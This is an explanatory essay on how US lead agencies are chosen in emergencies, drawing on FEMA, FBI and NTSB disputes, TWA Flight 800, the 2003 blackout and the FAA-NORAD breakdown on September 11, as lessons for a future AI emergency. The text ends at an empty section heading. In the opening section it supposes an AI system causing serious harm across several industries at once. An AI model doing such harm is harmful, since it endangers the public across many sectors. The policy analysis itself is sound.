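# Lead-agency disputes in past US crises and what they suggest for an AI emergency

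## How the United States decides which agency leads in an emergency

Which federal agency leads the United States government's response to an emergency depends on what has happened. It may be the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Coast Guard or the military, and state and local governments usually act before any of them. The lead agency is the one that a law, directive or plan makes responsible for coordinating the government's response. Its officials speak for the government in public and set up the structures in which the other agencies meet, but they seldom command anyone outside their own agency.

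Most incidents fit one type of emergency, so choosing a lead agency causes little trouble. Disputes begin when an event fits several types. For example, an airliner explosion may or may not be a bombing, a disease outbreak may be a crime, and a criminal hack of a pipeline company may also cause a gasoline shortage. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that did serious harm in several industries at once would create the same problem.

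Presidents and Congress have tried to reduce the number of agencies that could lead. Before 1979, more than 15 agencies shared responsibility for disaster preparedness and relief, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Disasters and the Department of Homeland Security* (2006), a hearing memorandum. President Carter then created FEMA to do that work, and in 2002 Congress placed FEMA inside a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Neither merger included the FBI or the Department of Defense.

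### Four layers that can each name a leader

Statutes have the most legal force. Congress uses them to give each department powers over particular subjects, such as aviation, disease or disaster relief, and the money to use those powers. Robert Roller, a FEMA planning chief who gave his personal views in Domestic Preparedness, points out that these powers are usually narrow and that the same laws prevent one cabinet secretary from directing another's work.

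The president can use a presidential directive, which is an instruction to his own departments, to assign the lead for a whole kind of event. President Clinton did this for terrorism in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-39* (1995), or PDD-39. A directive cannot repeal a statute, so directives tend to build on powers that agencies already hold. On its page *Presidential Decision Directives*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes the duties in PDD-39 as resting on "existing statutory authorities".

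Interagency plans go into more detail. Agencies negotiate and sign these plans to show their staff who does what at the scene. Six departments and agencies agreed to the U.S. Government's *Interagency Domestic Terrorism Concept of Operations Plan* (2001). They could amend it by consensus, and they agreed that it would not override anyone's statutory authority.

The fourth layer is the appointment of a particular person. In PDD-39, Clinton reserved the right to send a personal representative to oversee recovery after a terrorist attack with large-scale casualties, and he told his chief of staff to keep a list of current and former officials willing to go. Presidents also appoint crisis czars to coordinate agencies in a single crisis, usually without statutory power over those agencies.

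The layers can name different leaders because different people wrote them at different times and sorted emergencies differently. Congress mostly sorts by subject, presidents by cause, and planners by the type of work, while an appointment rests on the president's confidence in somebody. A later layer rarely cancels an earlier one. Even a single document can give two agencies the lead. Under PDD-39, the FBI led the operational response to terrorist incidents on US territory, but the Federal Aviation Administration kept "exclusive responsibility" for coordinating any law enforcement that affected the safety of people aboard a hijacked aircraft. Both rules applied to a hijacking by terrorists, so Clinton told the Justice Department to establish procedures for such cases with the other departments.

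During the 2009 influenza pandemic, HHS was the lead agency and had the legal powers over public health. But it had no confirmed secretary at first, so the Secretary of Homeland Security served as spokesperson under a role that a 2003 directive gave her office. Roller reports that the review afterwards found coordination problems, because there was no clear chain of command between her and the HHS officials using their own statutory powers.

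### Leading without giving orders

Directive authority is the power to give another agency orders. Coordination is much weaker. The 2001 terrorism plan's glossary defines "coordinate" as to "advance systematically an exchange of information" among the people who need it for their part in the response. A coordinating agency can therefore do everything its job requires and still fail to get a truck moved.

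The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003) made President Bush's Assistant for Homeland Security, a White House aide, responsible for coordinating policy on domestic incidents across the agencies (paragraph 11), but gave the assistant no authority to issue orders to a department, its officers or its employees (paragraph 13). If two departments disagreed about which of them should send medical teams to a city, the assistant could call a meeting, press both sides and take the dispute to the president, but could not impose a decision. The Principal Federal Official (PFO), whom the Secretary of Homeland Security could name under a 2004 plan to represent him at an incident, had similarly limited authority. *Failures in National Response Plan*, a chapter of the Senate's Hurricane Katrina investigation, found that the PFO was a "lead federal official" without authority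 to direct other federal officials.

Unity of command means that each person answers to only one superior. Unity of effort means that agencies work toward the same agreed objectives, whether or not they share a superior. The armed forces have unity of command, and Bush protected it in HSPD-5, under which orders run from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the military commander even when troops help civilian authorities at home. Civilian departments have no common superior below the president, so federal policy tends to call for unity of effort among them, as the White House (2016) did for significant cyber incidents in Presidential Policy Directive 41. In 2006, the House committee's staff wrote that in a catastrophe only the president appeared able to achieve even unity of effort among all the federal agencies.

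The term "unified command", which is standard in American emergency plans, adds to the confusion because it sounds like unity of command. Under the 2001 plan, it meant that officials from every agency with jurisdiction at the scene shared a command post, but each kept operational control of their own agency's people and equipment.

### Crisis management and consequence management

Until 2003, federal terrorism policy deliberately assigned two lead agencies. Under Presidential Decision Directive 39 (PDD-39), the FBI managed the government's response at the scene, and FEMA made sure that federal and state plans could deal with the effects on the population. A second directive reaffirmed the arrangement in 1998. Its public abstract, *Presidential Decision Directive-62*, calls the FBI's role "crisis management" and FEMA's "consequence management". The FBI, FEMA and five other agencies set out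 the details in a January 2001 plan, which FEMA announced that February in *Interagency Domestic Terrorism Concept of Operations Plan Published* (2001).

Crisis management covered anticipating, preventing and ending an attack, including surveillance, negotiation, forensics and making a bomb safe. The planners described it as mainly a law enforcement function, for which federal agencies had the primary legal authority. Consequence management covered protecting public health, restoring essential services and providing relief. State and local governments had the primary authority for this work, and federal agencies assisted them.

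To avoid having two equal leaders, the planners made one agency at a time the overall lead federal agency, starting with the FBI. If there was a credible threat, the head of the local FBI office would open a command post, which could grow into a joint operations center with a FEMA official in charge of a consequence management group. The FBI's on-scene commander acted as manager for the whole US government. FEMA led the relief work throughout but supported the FBI as overall leader until the Attorney General transferred that role to FEMA. The transfer was to happen once law enforcement had met its goals, no immediate threat remained and the government needed no further crisis management. The FBI commander would then hand over to the Federal Coordinating Officer (FCO), whom the Stafford Act requires the president to appoint to coordinate aid in a declared disaster.

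This sequence is clear on paper and suits a siege or a bomb threat fairly well, but it had some weaknesses. The planners included "assurance of public health and safety" in their definition of crisis management, so it overlapped with relief work on the subject most likely to cause a dispute. They also expected relief work to take priority once terrorists had used a weapon of mass destruction, yet the FBI would remain the overall leader for as long as a further threat existed. If the FBI and FEMA wanted the same scarce resources, their two senior officials at the center were to resolve the conflict or get a decision from "higher authority". The plan also depended heavily on there being a defined scene, and the planners themselves noted that a biological attack might not have one and might spread over several states.

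### HSPD-5 and the Secretary of Homeland Security

Bush dropped the division on February 28, 2003. In HSPD-5 he declared crisis and consequence management "a single, integrated function" and made the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incident management. The Secretary was to coordinate the government's resources in a terrorist attack, major disaster or other emergency if any one of four conditions held:

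1. A federal agency acting under its own authority asked for the Secretary's help.
2. State and local resources were overwhelmed and the authorities there had asked for federal assistance.
3. More than one federal agency had become substantially involved.
4. The president told the Secretary to take over.

The third condition alone covers almost any large emergency. But the Secretary gained less power than the title suggests, because Bush let every other agency keep its legal authorities. The Attorney General kept the lead in criminal investigations of terrorism, generally acting through the FBI, which preserved much of the old crisis management role under another name. The Secretary of Defense kept command of the troops, and the Secretary of State kept responsibility for international activities. Other agencies had a duty to cooperate with the Secretary of Homeland Security, but as Roller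 observes, the directive gave the Secretary no means of assigning them tasks or directing their actions.

In practice, the role has mattered less than its wording suggests. Roller wrote that no Secretary after 2009 had taken or been given overall responsibility for a major incident outside DHS's core missions. Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44), issued in 2016, sets out what a lead agency should do in incidents that the Stafford Act does not cover. Roller reads it as reflecting a preference for the agency with the most statutory authority over the type of incident. President Obama did not change HSPD-5 when he signed PPD-44. President Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (White House, 2025) listed both directives for review, with a view to revising, rescinding or replacing them.

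### What the Stafford Act triggers

The Stafford Act lets the president declare disasters and emergencies and release federal aid to states. Usually, a local government that cannot cope asks the governor to declare a state emergency. If the state's resources are also overwhelmed, the governor asks the president for a federal declaration, and FEMA may assess the damage and make a recommendation. The president can declare a major disaster only if a governor asks. In 2006 the House committee's staff estimated that this process took from a few hours to several weeks and that there were about 50 declarations a year.

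A declaration gives the president broad power to direct any federal agency to protect life and property or to help the states. He must also designate an FCO. FEMA, which exercises many of the Act's powers for him, can issue a "mission assignment", a task for another agency that is paid for by the Disaster Relief Fund. This is the closest any agency outside the White House comes to having authority to direct other agencies in a domestic emergency. FEMA can use a mission assignment to ask the Coast Guard for water rescues, but the Coast Guard decides how to carry them out. The FCO cannot command other agencies and is poorly placed to get a department as large as Defense to act.

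Without a declaration, agencies fall back on agreements with each other and on reimbursement under the Economy Act, a general law on purchases between agencies. Roller says the attacks of September 11, 2001 exposed this gap, and he presents HSPD-5 as part of the attempt to fill it. FEMA has meanwhile moved its description of its job further toward coordination. In late September 2026, its administrator, Cameron Hamilton, defined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services" (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). The administration's drive to abolish FEMA has faded, according to NPR's *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (2026).

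### Sector risk management agencies

Some federal departments also serve as sector risk management agencies, each with standing responsibility for working with one sector of critical infrastructure. The *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out President Biden's 2024 decision to reaffirm 16 such sectors. CISA, which is part of DHS, is the national coordinator across all of them. The Department of Energy is responsible for energy and the EPA for water, according to SecurityWeek. These agencies know the companies and equipment in their sectors, so they have a natural claim to a part in any emergency there. However, managing a sector's risks does not by itself give a department command of an emergency, and an incident that crosses sectors involves several of these agencies. Biden's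 memorandum is also on Trump's list for review.

### What "nobody was in charge" can mean

People who have lived through a badly run emergency often say that nobody was in charge. They may be describing any of three situations, which need different remedies.

Sometimes no agency claims the lead, because each thinks another is responsible or because nobody has yet recognized the event as an emergency. Naming a lead agency beforehand would help.

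Sometimes several agencies claim the lead role, each with a valid text to support its claim. Bruce Baughman, the Alabama emergency director who also headed the state emergency managers' association, told senators that in Louisiana after Katrina "we had two people in charge". Another designation could easily add a third. The agencies lack a person who can rank their claims and does so quickly.

Sometimes everyone knows who the leader is, but the leader cannot act because the agencies with the resources do not have to obey or because the facts have not reached the leader. A clearer organization chart would not fix either problem. An emergency can shift from one of these conditions to another within a day.

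Five questions help to tell them apart, and they apply to every case from TWA Flight 800 to COVID-19:

1. What rule was in force, in which of the four layers, and did the officials on duty know it?
2. Who claimed the lead or declined it, and on what grounds?
3. Who broke the tie, and when?
4. What harm can investigators trace to the dispute itself, such as hours lost, an order that never arrived or contradictory advice to the public?
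5. What else could explain that harm?

Claims about the harm caused by command disputes need care, because such disputes are easy to see and easy to blame. Roller writes that the official review of Katrina treated conflict between the Principal Federal Official and the Federal Coordinating Officer as a significant contributor to the massive loss of life. Senate investigators, in their chapter on the response plan, say only that the unclear division between the two posts was an obstacle to an effective, coordinated response. They also cite other failures. The Department of Homeland Security had held only one large exercise of the plan before the storm and had never issued the plan's supplement for catastrophes. Either failure could have slowed the response even with one undisputed leader on the ground.

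## Attack or accident: TWA Flight 800 and the 2003 blackout

At about 8:31 p.m. on July 17, 1996, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 800, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris, exploded and fell into the Atlantic off Long Island. All 230 people aboard died. The crew sent no distress call, and most of the wreckage lay on the sea floor more than 100 feet down. For weeks nobody could say whether a bomb, a missile or a fault in the aircraft had destroyed it, and the choice of lead agency depended on the answer.

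The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transportation accidents and determines their probable cause. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, its investigation of an aircraft accident has priority over any other federal agency's. It must let other agencies take part where appropriate, but not in determining the probable cause. In 1996, this priority had no exception for suspected crimes. However, Congress let other agencies investigate accidents under their own laws and question witnesses directly, and it required all the agencies to exchange information promptly.

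The FBI had several such laws. Lewis Schiliro, a senior agent at the scene who later headed the FBI's New York office, cited the federal statutes on terrorism, destruction of aircraft, crime aboard aircraft and false statements. His testimony is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000), the record of a hearing that Senator Charles Grassley chaired in May 1999. A year before the crash, President Clinton's PDD-39 had also given the FBI the lead in responding to terrorist incidents. So the FBI could open a criminal inquiry while the NTSB kept priority.

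The overlap had existed for decades without causing much trouble. The two agencies had an agreement on accident investigations dating from 1977. William Tobin, the FBI laboratory's chief metallurgist at the time of the crash, had worked on disasters with the NTSB for about 25 years. He told the senators that Flight 800 was an aberration, and that an FBI materials scientist usually worked beside the NTSB's staff and called in more agents if there were signs of a crime.

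### Why the FBI did not wait

Within a day, several apparently credible witnesses had told investigators they saw flare-like objects rising before the aircraft came down. Two days after the crash, missile analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency joined the FBI's interviews and reported that many of the descriptions were consistent with a shoulder-launched missile. Ramzi Yousef was on trial in New York at the time for plotting to blow up 12 American airliners at once. Schiliro argued mainly that an attacker might still be at large beneath the flight path of one of the country's busiest airports. He thought this called for an immediate and aggressive investigation whether the chance of a crime was 10 percent or 90 percent.

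The same suspicion justifies collecting evidence early, because some of it will be lost if investigators wait. Agents set up roadside checkpoints, canvassed marinas, examined stolen and abandoned boats and collected police reports of suspicious behavior near the coast. They would have struggled to reconstruct much of this if they had waited months for the NTSB to rule out a mechanical fault. Prosecutors also need a reliable record of everyone who has held each item, known as a chain of custody, which nobody can create afterwards.

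A tribute in the Congressional Record (1999) to James Kallstrom, who ran the FBI's inquiry, adds a political reason. Millions of Americans had assumed a bomb or missile brought down the plane, and the government had to show them it was doing everything it could to catch whoever was responsible.

These are good reasons for the FBI to have started investigating at once, but weaker reasons for it to have controlled the NTSB's access to the wreckage, which most of the complaints were about.

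### Control of the hangar

Recovery crews brought up about a million pieces of the aircraft. Investigators examined and partly reassembled them in a former Grumman plant at Calverton, Long Island, where the FBI ran security. Henry Hughes, the NTSB investigator who set up the reconstruction area, estimated that the FBI and other outside staff outnumbered his colleagues in the hangar by about 100 to one.

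Photographs were an early source of conflict. The FBI banned private cameras, had its own photographer take the pictures and insisted on developing all the film. Michael Marx, who headed the NTSB's materials laboratory, told the senators that he never received the photographs he had ordered in October 1996. Frank Zakar, an NTSB metallurgist, handed in film showing the layout of the whole operation, which his managers had asked to see, and never got it back. Schiliro explained that the FBI needed the negatives because any photograph might become evidence. The rule made sense for a trial, but it left the NTSB without records of the structure whose break-up it was trying to explain. Marx eventually defied the ban and used his own camera, and a more senior FBI official then allowed it.

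The NTSB also had trouble tracking parts sent to the FBI laboratory in Washington. When Zakar's team asked for a list, agents offered only to read the items aloud for him to write down. FBI managers separately brought in scientists from Brookhaven National Laboratory to study small holes in the fuselage, although Marx said the scientists had never examined aircraft wreckage. Schiliro defended the extra testing, saying the government had no forensic data on what a missile strike does to an airliner.

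Hughes had many complaints about how the FBI handled the evidence. He saw an agent hammering a piece of wreckage flat. Seats ended up in a dumpster, along with seat covers the FBI had decided to remove. Victims' clothing grew moldy and lost its value as evidence when a refrigerated truck ran out of fuel. Parts also disappeared from his hangar, and when the FBI finally acted on his complaints, it found two or three of its own agents there at 3 a.m. on a Saturday. Schiliro accepted that there may have been mistakes in handling so many pieces but said his staff had made every attempt to maintain the chain of custody.

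Some of the resistance came from inside the FBI. A supervisor ordered Tobin to have 1,000 random samples cut from the aircraft, and Tobin refused. He thought the tests were scientifically pointless and doubted that the FBI had the legal authority, because under Title 49 this was not "our aircraft to be carving up".

Schiliro testified that on the morning after the crash, the FBI offered the NTSB a place at all witness interviews. The NTSB employees at the hearing had worked on the wreckage, and Grassley did not ask them about the offer. Tobin described a different argument, over how much the witnesses' accounts could prove. Colleagues kept telling him that some 260 witnesses could not be wrong. He answered that the metal showed no missile damage and that, because sound takes time to travel, most people would have looked up only after the first explosion. A CIA analysis later supported him.

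### Press statements and the ATF report

In August 1996 chemists found traces of explosives on parts of the aircraft. According to Tobin, Kallstrom told him at very close range and in crude terms that it was a bomb. Tobin believed that a public announcement was imminent and warned Kallstrom that he would not support it. Kallstrom did not testify at the hearing, so this account is Tobin's alone. In its statements on August 23 and 30, the FBI disclosed the traces but said it could not conclude that an explosive device had brought down the aircraft. In September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that police had used the same aircraft in June to train dogs to find explosives, which could explain the traces.

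Tobin estimated that by the middle of that month, nearly all of the FBI's bomb technicians and metallurgists and the NTSB's investigators agreed that the wreckage showed no sign of a bomb or missile. The criminal inquiry continued for another 14 months.

During that time, three investigators from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which investigates fires and explosions, wrote their own report on the crash. Dated January 20, 1997, it attributed the crash to an explosion of fuel and air in the center tank, probably with a mechanical cause. Andrew Vita, who oversaw ATF's field operations, testified that the FBI was reluctant to accept the report when ATF delivered it that March. He had written in notes from the time that possibly 100 similar aircraft had the same configuration and that ATF was under orders not to release the information.

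It is still unclear whether the FBI passed the report on to the NTSB. Schiliro produced a copy of a letter from Kallstrom to the NTSB's chairman, dated March 17, 1997. It enclosed the report, which Kallstrom described as "unsolicited and premature", but the NTSB's mail log had no record of the letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*, Grassley's inquiry found no indication that the NTSB had received the report.

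Grassley accused the FBI of risking public safety, but Vita's own evidence weakens the charge. Vita had checked with one of the report's authors, who told him that NTSB staff had helped develop the theory and already knew what the report contained. The quarrel does show that the safety and criminal inquiries had incompatible needs. Safety investigators wanted to circulate the theory before they could prove it, in case a design flaw brought down another aircraft. Prosecutors did not want an official document blaming a mechanical fault, because a defendant could use it in court.

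### How the inquiries ended

The FBI closed its inquiry in November 1997, after 16 months, having found no evidence that a crime had caused the crash. The NTSB continued for almost three more years and adopted its final report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), on August 23, 2000. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary (2001), a flammable mixture of fuel vapor and air had exploded in the center wing tank. The likely ignition source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring.

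The dispute probably accounts for only a small part of those four years. The NTSB did most of its remaining work after the FBI had left, and Marx testified that by December 1996 his colleagues already had evidence of an explosion in the fuel tank and were trying to find out whether something else had set it off. The definite losses were film, clothing and other physical evidence, along with a lot of experts' time. No witness linked the damaged evidence to a wrong conclusion about the cause. But if there had been a bomb, the same lapses could have damaged a prosecution, which was the FBI's reason for taking control.

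### The 2000 amendment

At the hearing, Schiliro agreed that the NTSB leads until somebody determines that there was a criminal act. He added that each case needed its own judgment, because the FBI also receives intelligence that has nothing to do with the crash site. Neither of them could say who made that determination or how much evidence it required. Congress answered both questions on November 1, 2000, in the National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act, which changed section 1131 of Title 49. For an aircraft accident, the procedure now works like this:

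1. The NTSB starts with priority over every other federal investigation.
2. If a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional criminal act and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB must consult that agency and take the steps needed to preserve the evidence. It keeps its priority at this stage.
3. The Attorney General, in consultation with the NTSB's chair, decides whether circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. If the Attorney General decides that they do and notifies the NTSB, it must give up priority to the FBI.
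4. The NTSB keeps its authority to continue its own investigation, and the agencies must still exchange appropriate information in good time.

The chair has a right to be consulted but no veto, so one named official, the Attorney General, makes the decision. The standard is also fairly low, since the Attorney General has to find only that the circumstances reasonably indicate that a crime may have occurred. Given the missile analysts' assessment, an Attorney General could plausibly have given the FBI priority over Flight 800 within two or three days. The FBI might therefore still have led under the amendment, but everyone in the hangar would have known who made the decision and when.

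Because the amendment also requires the act to be "intentional," suspected carelessness is not enough to transfer priority, although prosecutors can still pursue it under other laws. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing warned that if the government treats ordinary accidents as crimes, aviation employees will invoke their Fifth Amendment right to silence and the NTSB will lose one of its best sources.

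Section 1131 has no step for returning priority to the NTSB if the evidence no longer points to a crime. In the Flight 800 case, the FBI could lawfully have kept priority from September 1996, when its own specialists had stopped seeing signs of a bomb, until it chose to close its inquiry.

Congress left the agencies to settle details that priority alone does not, such as who develops the film or which laboratory gets a part first. It gave them a year to revise their 1977 agreement in line with the amendment. In December 2003, after further changes to the law, it ordered another revision within a year and told them to send a copy to two congressional committees. The FBI had told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 1999 that preliminary talks on a memorandum had begun and that each agency would start training the other's investigators.

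### The blackout of August 14, 2003

The NTSB's priority covers only transportation. On August 14, 2003, shortly after 4 p.m., the power went out across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The grid lost some 61,800 megawatts of load. Parts of the United States had no electricity for up to four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

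The blackout came less than two years after September 11 and a few days after the Blaster computer worm began spreading, so sabotage was an obvious possibility. American officials said within hours that they had seen no sign of terrorism, and President Bush told the public that evening that it was not a terrorist act. Canadian officials at first blamed a lightning strike in New York State and then a fire at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, neither of which had happened. The Americans turned out to be right about terrorism, but at that point nobody in either country knew what had caused the blackout.

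The next day Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien set up a joint task force. The US Secretary of Energy and Canada's natural resources minister chaired it. The Secretary of Homeland Security was an ordinary member, although Bush had made him the principal federal official for domestic incidents less than six months earlier. The task force's three working groups, on the electric system, nuclear plants and security, each included officials from both countries and worked in parallel.

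The electric system group traced the start of the blackout to Ohio. At 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, stopped working. The operators did not realize this, so they had no warning when three of their high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. Power shifted to other lines and overloaded them, and just after 4:05 p.m. the failure began to spread beyond the operators' control. In its final report in April 2004, the task force blamed inadequate tree trimming, poor awareness of the state of the grid, and weak support from the regional organizations that were supposed to oversee it.

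The software failure was also within the security group's remit, because a saboteur might well begin by disabling a control room's alarms. The group found no evidence that malicious acts had caused or contributed to the blackout. It did not find al-Qaeda's claim of responsibility credible, and it saw no sign that the computer worms then circulating had significantly affected the power system. The nuclear group concluded that the reactors had shut down in response to the disturbance and had not started it.

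### Handover or parallel inquiries

Under the 2000 amendment, one agency leads until an official decides that the case is another agency's responsibility. The blackout task force instead ran parallel inquiries under joint leadership. The Flight 800 investigation was also parallel in practice, but that did not prevent a fight over the evidence. Schiliro described separate groups for mechanical failure and law enforcement, but nobody below the president was in charge of both, and the groups did not have to produce a common report.

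When only one agency can hold a piece of evidence, a handover makes it clear who decides. But the Attorney General has to judge the likely cause when the least is known about it, and the agency that takes over then has a reason to keep looking for the kind of cause that put it in charge. Parallel inquiries don't require that early judgment. Engineers could start studying FirstEnergy's software without first showing that the failure was accidental, and security analysts could stay involved without finding an attacker.

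But the blackout was a much easier test. Investigators can copy computer logs, whereas Hughes and the FBI's bomb technicians needed the same seats. Much of the evidence in an AI incident could also be copied. The task force also had no suspects and no trial to protect, and it didn't have to run the emergency because the utilities were restoring the power. If the security group had found an intruder in FirstEnergy's computers, prosecutors would probably have wanted to keep the details secret while the engineers wanted to warn other utilities. The co-chairs would then have faced the same choice Kallstrom did with the ATF report, but they were ministers from different governments and neither could overrule the other.

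## The FAA, NORAD and the shootdown order on September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, the FAA and the military had less than two hours to deal with four hijackings, while the FBI and the NTSB had years to argue over Flight 800. Al-Qaeda hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center and a third into the Pentagon. They crashed the fourth in Pennsylvania as passengers fought to retake it.

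The FAA ran air traffic control, so its staff held most of the government's information about the four aircraft. The fighters belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. Officials understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order a pilot to shoot down an airliner. The 9/11 Commission, an independent panel, reconstructed the morning from tapes, radar data, logs and interviews.

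### The hijacking protocol

The FAA and the military had last handled a hijacking together in 1993. Under their protocol, a request for fighters had to go up through one organization and down through another:

1. The pilot would tell the air traffic controller about the hijacking by radio, or by setting the transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude, to code 7500.
2. The controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the report up to FAA headquarters in Washington.
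3. The hijack coordinator at headquarters, a senior security official, would ask the National Military Command Center (NMCC) at the Pentagon for an escort aircraft.
4. The NMCC would seek approval from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.
5. Orders would then go down NORAD's chain of command to one of its three sectors in the United States, which would launch the fighters.

The protocol called for the escort to fly five miles directly behind the airliner and watch it, not intercept it. It assumed that the aircraft would be easy to identify, that there would be time to go through both chains of command, and that the hijackers did not intend to crash. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator in 2001, told a 9/11 Commission hearing in June 2004 that the aim had always been to get the aircraft on the ground and start negotiating. A slow chain of command did little harm in a hijacking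 of that kind. On September 11, the hijackers turned off three of the four transponders, flew the aircraft themselves and crashed each one within 50 minutes of seizing it.

Commission staff also found that most managers at FAA headquarters remembered little or nothing of the protocol. The staff had trouble finding two witnesses who named the same person as that day's hijack coordinator. Jeff Griffith, a senior air traffic official, replied that managers in the field trained on the procedures every year. Both accounts may be right, since the field offices reacted faster than headquarters that morning.

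NORAD had only 14 fighters on alert in the United States, at seven sites. Its northeast sector, based in Rome, New York, could call on four of them, two at Otis on Cape Cod and two at Langley in Virginia. NORAD's commanders had come to see their job as defense against attacks from abroad. Their exercises assumed that a hostile airliner would come from another country, which would give them time to identify it.

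### How much warning the military had

The 9/11 Commission found that the northeast sector had useful warning of only one hijacking.

| Flight | What the FAA knew | When the sector heard | Crash | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American 11 | Boston controller recognized a hijacking at about 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, North Tower | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | New York controller suspected a hijacking at 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03, South Tower | None |
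| American 77 | Indianapolis controller lost it at 8:56; national command center feared a hijacking by 9:21 | 9:34, as a missing aircraft | 9:38, Pentagon | None of a hijacking |
| United 93 | Cleveland controller heard a bomb threat at 9:32; headquarters knew of the hijacking by 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03, Pennsylvania | None |

Part of the delay came from inside the FAA. When a New York manager tried to report United 175 at about 8:55, the regional managers were discussing another hijacked aircraft, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed. The Indianapolis controller handling American 77 did not know about the other hijackings and thought the aircraft had crashed. For eight minutes, his radar system did not display the signals that would have shown it turning around. He and his managers then searched to the west while the plane flew east toward Washington.

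The military learned by chance that American 77 was missing, when its air defense sector called an FAA center to ask about American 11. Two minutes later the FAA's Boston center reported an unidentified aircraft six miles from the White House. The military then had at most a minute or two to react, and the fighters from Langley were about 150 miles away.

### What controllers gained by breaking the protocol

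By 8:32, security staff at FAA headquarters were discussing American 11, but they had not asked the Pentagon for fighters. Managers at the FAA's Boston Center stopped waiting and tried to reach the military through an FAA facility on Cape Cod. They also tried an alert site in Atlantic City, not knowing that it no longer existed. At 8:38 they reached NORAD's northeast sector and asked for fighters.

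Colonel Robert Marr, the sector's commander, ordered the two Otis fighters to battle stations and called General Larry Arnold, who commanded NORAD's continental region. Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." Arnold told the 9/11 Commission that he could launch fighters himself but needed approval to intercept a hijacked airliner.

The shortcut produced the only useful warning of the day, but that warning was still too short. At 8:46, as American 11 hit the North Tower, Marr's staff ordered the fighters to take off. The pilots were in the air by 8:53 but had no target, so they flew to military airspace off Long Island. They reached Manhattan at 9:25, 22 minutes after the second crash.

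Controllers at Cleveland Center asked for permission and fared worse. At 9:36 they asked the FAA's national command center in Herndon, Virginia, whether anyone had requested fighters for United 93, and they offered to call a nearby base themselves. Herndon told them people well above them had to make that decision. Thirteen minutes later Herndon raised the question with headquarters, where an official answered, "Oh, God, I don't know," and added that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters never asked the military for help. If Cleveland had called the military at 9:36, as Boston had done an hour earlier, the sector would have learned of the flight 27 minutes before it crashed.

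Direct calls could also spread false reports. At 9:21, Boston Center told the sector that American 11, which had crashed 35 minutes earlier, was still in the air and heading for Washington. The sector launched the Langley fighters in response. Boston had heard the report from FAA headquarters, so the official route would not necessarily have stopped it. The launch order did not give the target's location, and the pilots followed a standard departure plan that took them east over the ocean. However, the mistaken launch also put armed fighters over Washington soon after 10:00.

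The FAA acted decisively when it used its own powers. At 9:25 the Herndon command center stopped all takeoffs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing the idea. After the Pentagon crash, Ben Sliney, the center's operations manager, who was on his first day in the job, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 did so without incident. Sliney testified that he believed he had the authority, and Belger agreed. FAA managers ordered local ground stops every day, so these orders differed from routine ones mainly in scale, whereas requesting fighters was someone else's job.

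### Separate conference calls

The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a staff statement from June 2004, notes that no decision-maker in Washington had perfect information that morning. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon had each started a conference call by 9:30 to bring the agencies together, but before 10:00 none of the calls included the right officials from both the FAA and the Defense Department.

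The FAA opened a conference call about the hijackings at about 9:20. An officer from the Pentagon's National Military Command Center joined but listened only occasionally, because he heard little of value and had other work. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, assumed that the Pentagon was following everything, as it had in every hijacking during his 30-year career, and did not check.

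At 9:25 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, started a video conference. Senior FAA officials took part, including the administrator, Jane Garvey. The 9/11 Commission could not establish who represented the Defense Department, but it found that nobody managing the military response took part in the first hour.

The Pentagon's call began at 9:29 and included NORAD. The president, vice president and secretary of defense all joined it at various times. Operators struggled to add the FAA because they had equipment problems and could not find secure telephone numbers. Charles Leidig, the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center that morning, told the 9/11 Commission that operators also opened an ordinary line to the FAA but that information still arrived indirectly. The FAA representative who joined the call at 10:17, after all four aircraft had crashed, had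 no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's decision-makers.

The NMCC therefore learned about United 93 from the White House, which had heard from the Secret Service, which had heard from the FAA. In Herndon, Sliney had military liaison staff on hand. He testified that "if you tell the military you've told the military," and he thought the armed forces knew everything he did.

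Commissioner John Lehman asked General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had been in charge: NORAD's commander, Myers himself, the NMCC, the secretary of defense or the FAA. Lehman said the Commission had been unable to find out. Myers answered that command and control had been in place and that the responsible generals had been at their posts. This fairly described the military's chain of command, but nobody below the president had authority over both the FAA and NORAD. President Bush was at a school in Florida until 9:35, and nobody traveling with him appears to have been in contact with the Pentagon.

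### The order that did not reach the pilots

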